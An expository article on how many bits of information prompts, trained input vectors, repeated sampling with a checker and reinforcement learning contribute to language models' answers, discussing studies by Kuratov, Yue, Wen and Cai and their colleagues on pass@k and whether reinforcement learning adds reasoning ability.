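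In other cases, the prompt contains the whole text. Almost any chat model will produce a poem if the prompt is "Repeat the following poem" followed by the poem, but that prompt is longer than the output. Information about the text is harder to notice in a prompt found by a search program, because the prompt may look like a few meaningless symbols. Such a prompt can still contain up to log₂ V bits per token, where V is the vocabulary size, or about 17 bits for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

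A language model's first step turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A developer can skip this step and supply the vectors directly. Each number can take many thousands of values, so one vector can carry much more information than one token.

Kuratov and colleagues measured how much information about a text a single input vector can give a model. They placed an adjustable vector in front of the text, kept the model's weights fixed, and used gradient descent to adjust the vector until the model predicted the text correctly. They trained a separate vector for each text, for up to 5,000 steps. The next table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The information gain is how many fewer bits the text takes to encode when the model has the vector.

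| Text | Longest text restored from one vector | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The model could restore twice as much ordinary text as random text, because it can already predict much of ordinary text. The vector supplied nearly the same number of bits for random text, fan fiction and old books. The old books, which may have been in the training data, gave no real advantage over the fan fiction, which the model can't have memorised because it appeared after training.

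If we count the vector as one token, the compression ratio is 1,568. But the vector consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is more than the roughly 52,000 bits the text takes up uncompressed.

Such a vector adds between 4,866 and 65,536 bits to the description length. The upper figure is the vector's stored size, a safe limit that coarser rounding of its numbers might reduce. Even the lower figure is more than the 4,358-bit program that brought Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. If a single trained vector improves a model's score on a task, the vector might therefore contain much of the solution. Several vectors can hold more, and with 16 of them the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B restored 7,168 tokens.

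### The cost of a lucky sample

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many outputs. Specifying an output of probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. For example, if a sender and receiver have the same model and the same source of pseudorandom numbers, they can generate the same sequence of attempts. The sender then transmits the number of the first attempt that produces the desired output. That number is typically around 1/p, so writing it takes about −log₂ p bits.

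An output that appears once in 1,000 attempts takes about 10 bits to specify. One with a probability of one in a trillion takes about 40, which is still a short description of a long text. Finding that text by chance would take about a trillion attempts, but someone who already has it can specify it in 40 bits without making those attempts.

If several outputs are acceptable, p is their total probability. Any particular wording of a correct solution to a maths problem may be extremely unlikely, but if half of all attempts are correct, getting a correct solution takes only 1 bit.

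Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so saying that the model can produce a text doesn't distinguish that text from any other. Suppose an untrained model gives equal probability to all 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary. A particular text of 100 tokens then takes 1,562 bits to encode, the same as writing out the tokens without a model. A trained model contributes something to the text only if encoding the text with it takes fewer bits than that.

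### Repeated attempts and a checker

Researchers often measure a model's ability by the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts, called pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 1% of the time on every problem would have a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%.

To estimate pass@k with less random variation, researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate for that problem is

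1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. This is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one.

Each attempt has to go through a checker, which compares the answer with the correct one or runs a program against tests. By picking out the successful attempt, the checker supplies 8 bits of information if there are 256 attempts and 10 bits if there are 1,024.

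For some problems, 10 bits are enough to specify the whole answer. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which researchers often use to test language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so specifying one takes just under 10 bits. A program that tried every number in turn would solve every problem within 1,000 attempts. A program that guessed at random each time would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts, or about 19 of the 30 problems in a year's exams.

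Suppose a correct answer to a programming test is a 600-character program, which takes 4,800 bits to write out and perhaps 2,000 after compression. If a model produces it within 1,024 attempts, choosing the correct attempt supplies at most 10 of those bits, and the rest must come from the model or the prompt. A high pass@k is therefore good evidence that the behaviour is already present only when choosing among the attempts supplies few bits compared with the number in a correct answer.

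Someone also has to supply these bits again for every problem, unlike the bits in a prompt. A 1,000-bit prompt is still 1,000 bits whether it is used on 100 problems or a million. Choosing among 1,024 attempts can supply up to 10 bits per problem, which is 1,000 bits over 100 problems and 10 million over a million. A program of fixed length can't contain all those choices, so a pass@1,024 of 80% doesn't mean that a short program makes the model score 80%.

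The exception is a task that includes a way to check answers. If every programming problem comes with tests, a short program can run the model repeatedly, test each result and stop at the first success. This program is perhaps a few hundred bits long and works for any number of problems, though it may take up to 1,024 times as long to run as a single attempt. But a user with a maths problem normally has no answer key to check against.

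### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Pass@k is central to a dispute about what language models learn from reinforcement learning when a checker marks only their final answers. This training may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then did better. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, a model with 32 billion weights given 128 attempts solved about 9% more problems before reinforcement learning than after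 it.

The table shows one of their experiments, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard maths problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
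| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, the success rate for single attempts more than quadrupled, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell slightly. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model choose its existing solutions more efficiently but also lose some of the rarer ones.

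Comparing individual problems gives a similar result. On the AIME problems from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the original also solved. Of about 50 programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the original did not solve.

The pattern is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Six versions of the model, each trained more briefly with a different reinforcement learning method, all solved slightly more of the 500 MATH500 problems within 256 attempts than the original model. The largest gain was only 6 problems, which is not a loss but is too small to amount to a new ability.

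#### The objection about guessing

The maths results are vulnerable to guessing. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME, random guessing would be expected to solve 19 problems, as many as the trained model did. The models don't guess uniformly at random, but a model that tries many half-finished arguments could still reach some correct answers by luck, and a less consistent model would do so more often.

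Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the original and trained models each solved 25 such problems. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. For AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the answers looked easy to guess. Among the hardest of the remaining 18, they found sound solutions to 5 problems from the original model and to 4 from the trained one.

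These checks show that the original model's successes weren't all luck. But a lead of 5 problems to 4 is far too small to show that the original model can solve more. The programming results are better evidence, because guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned the objection into a measure that counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By this measure, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A language model with 8 billion weights judged the reasoning, and the researchers confirmed by manual checks that it was reliable. Such a judge might still favour the style of reasoning models, which would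 help the trained version.

They also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. Attempts with sound reasoning then receive more reward on average, so training makes them more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer. This argument assumes the model already produces some sound reasoning, so it is compatible with the view that training mainly makes existing solutions more likely.

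Their result suggests that, on some problems, getting a sound solution from the original model takes more than 10 bits. It can't show that the original model has no such solution, because one might turn up after 5,000 attempts. No finite number of attempts can distinguish an absent solution from a rare one, so estimating the number of bits needed is more informative than asking whether a model can solve a problem at all.

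Wen and colleagues report other conflicting results. Liu and colleagues found new patterns of reasoning after reinforcement learning, but also a drop in pass@k. Chen and colleagues found that their trained model stayed significantly ahead of the original model up to 1,024 attempts, especially on recent programming problems, and concluded that the original model was probably guessing. Chen and colleagues' result is the strongest counterevidence among these because programming problems are the hardest to answer correctly by luck.

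#### What the improvement is worth in bits

Reinforcement learning can greatly reduce the information needed to specify correct solutions, even if it never makes a new problem solvable. Suppose it raises the chance of solving each of 10,000 problems from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2. Specifying a correct solution then takes 1 bit instead of 6, a reduction of 50,000 bits over the whole set. The change to the weights has to be described only once, and it can be very small for a model that is already close to a good score, as the 208-bit adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was.

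Whether the original model "already had" the ability then depends on the required score. The model needs almost no added information to succeed once in 256 attempts, but to be right on the first attempt it needs the change to its weights, whose description length measures how much was missing.

The number of bits a solution requires also helps predict whether reinforcement learning can find it. Yue and colleagues used 8 attempts per problem in each round of training. If a solution requires 8 bits, meaning that it appears in 1 of 256 attempts, a group of 8 attempts contains one about 3% of the time. At 40 bits, a success would practically never occur during training.

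Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how this affects a common training method, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If all the attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is most likely to happen with problems beyond the model's current reach.

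They remedy this by supplying some solutions from outside. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times and picked 20 problems that it solved rarely or not at all. A teacher model wrote solutions to these problems, and the model trained on those solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning. They tested five models on two years of AIME and on MATH500. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points over the original models.

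Some of the extra AIME answers could be lucky guesses, since 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of the problems. But both kinds of training had the same number of attempts, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 60 solutions from the teacher are the more important change. A reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, and none when every attempt is certain to fail, whereas a written solution can contain an entire method. The gain is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning alone can make those problems solvable. The gain is also consistent with a comparison by Yue and colleagues, in which a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts.
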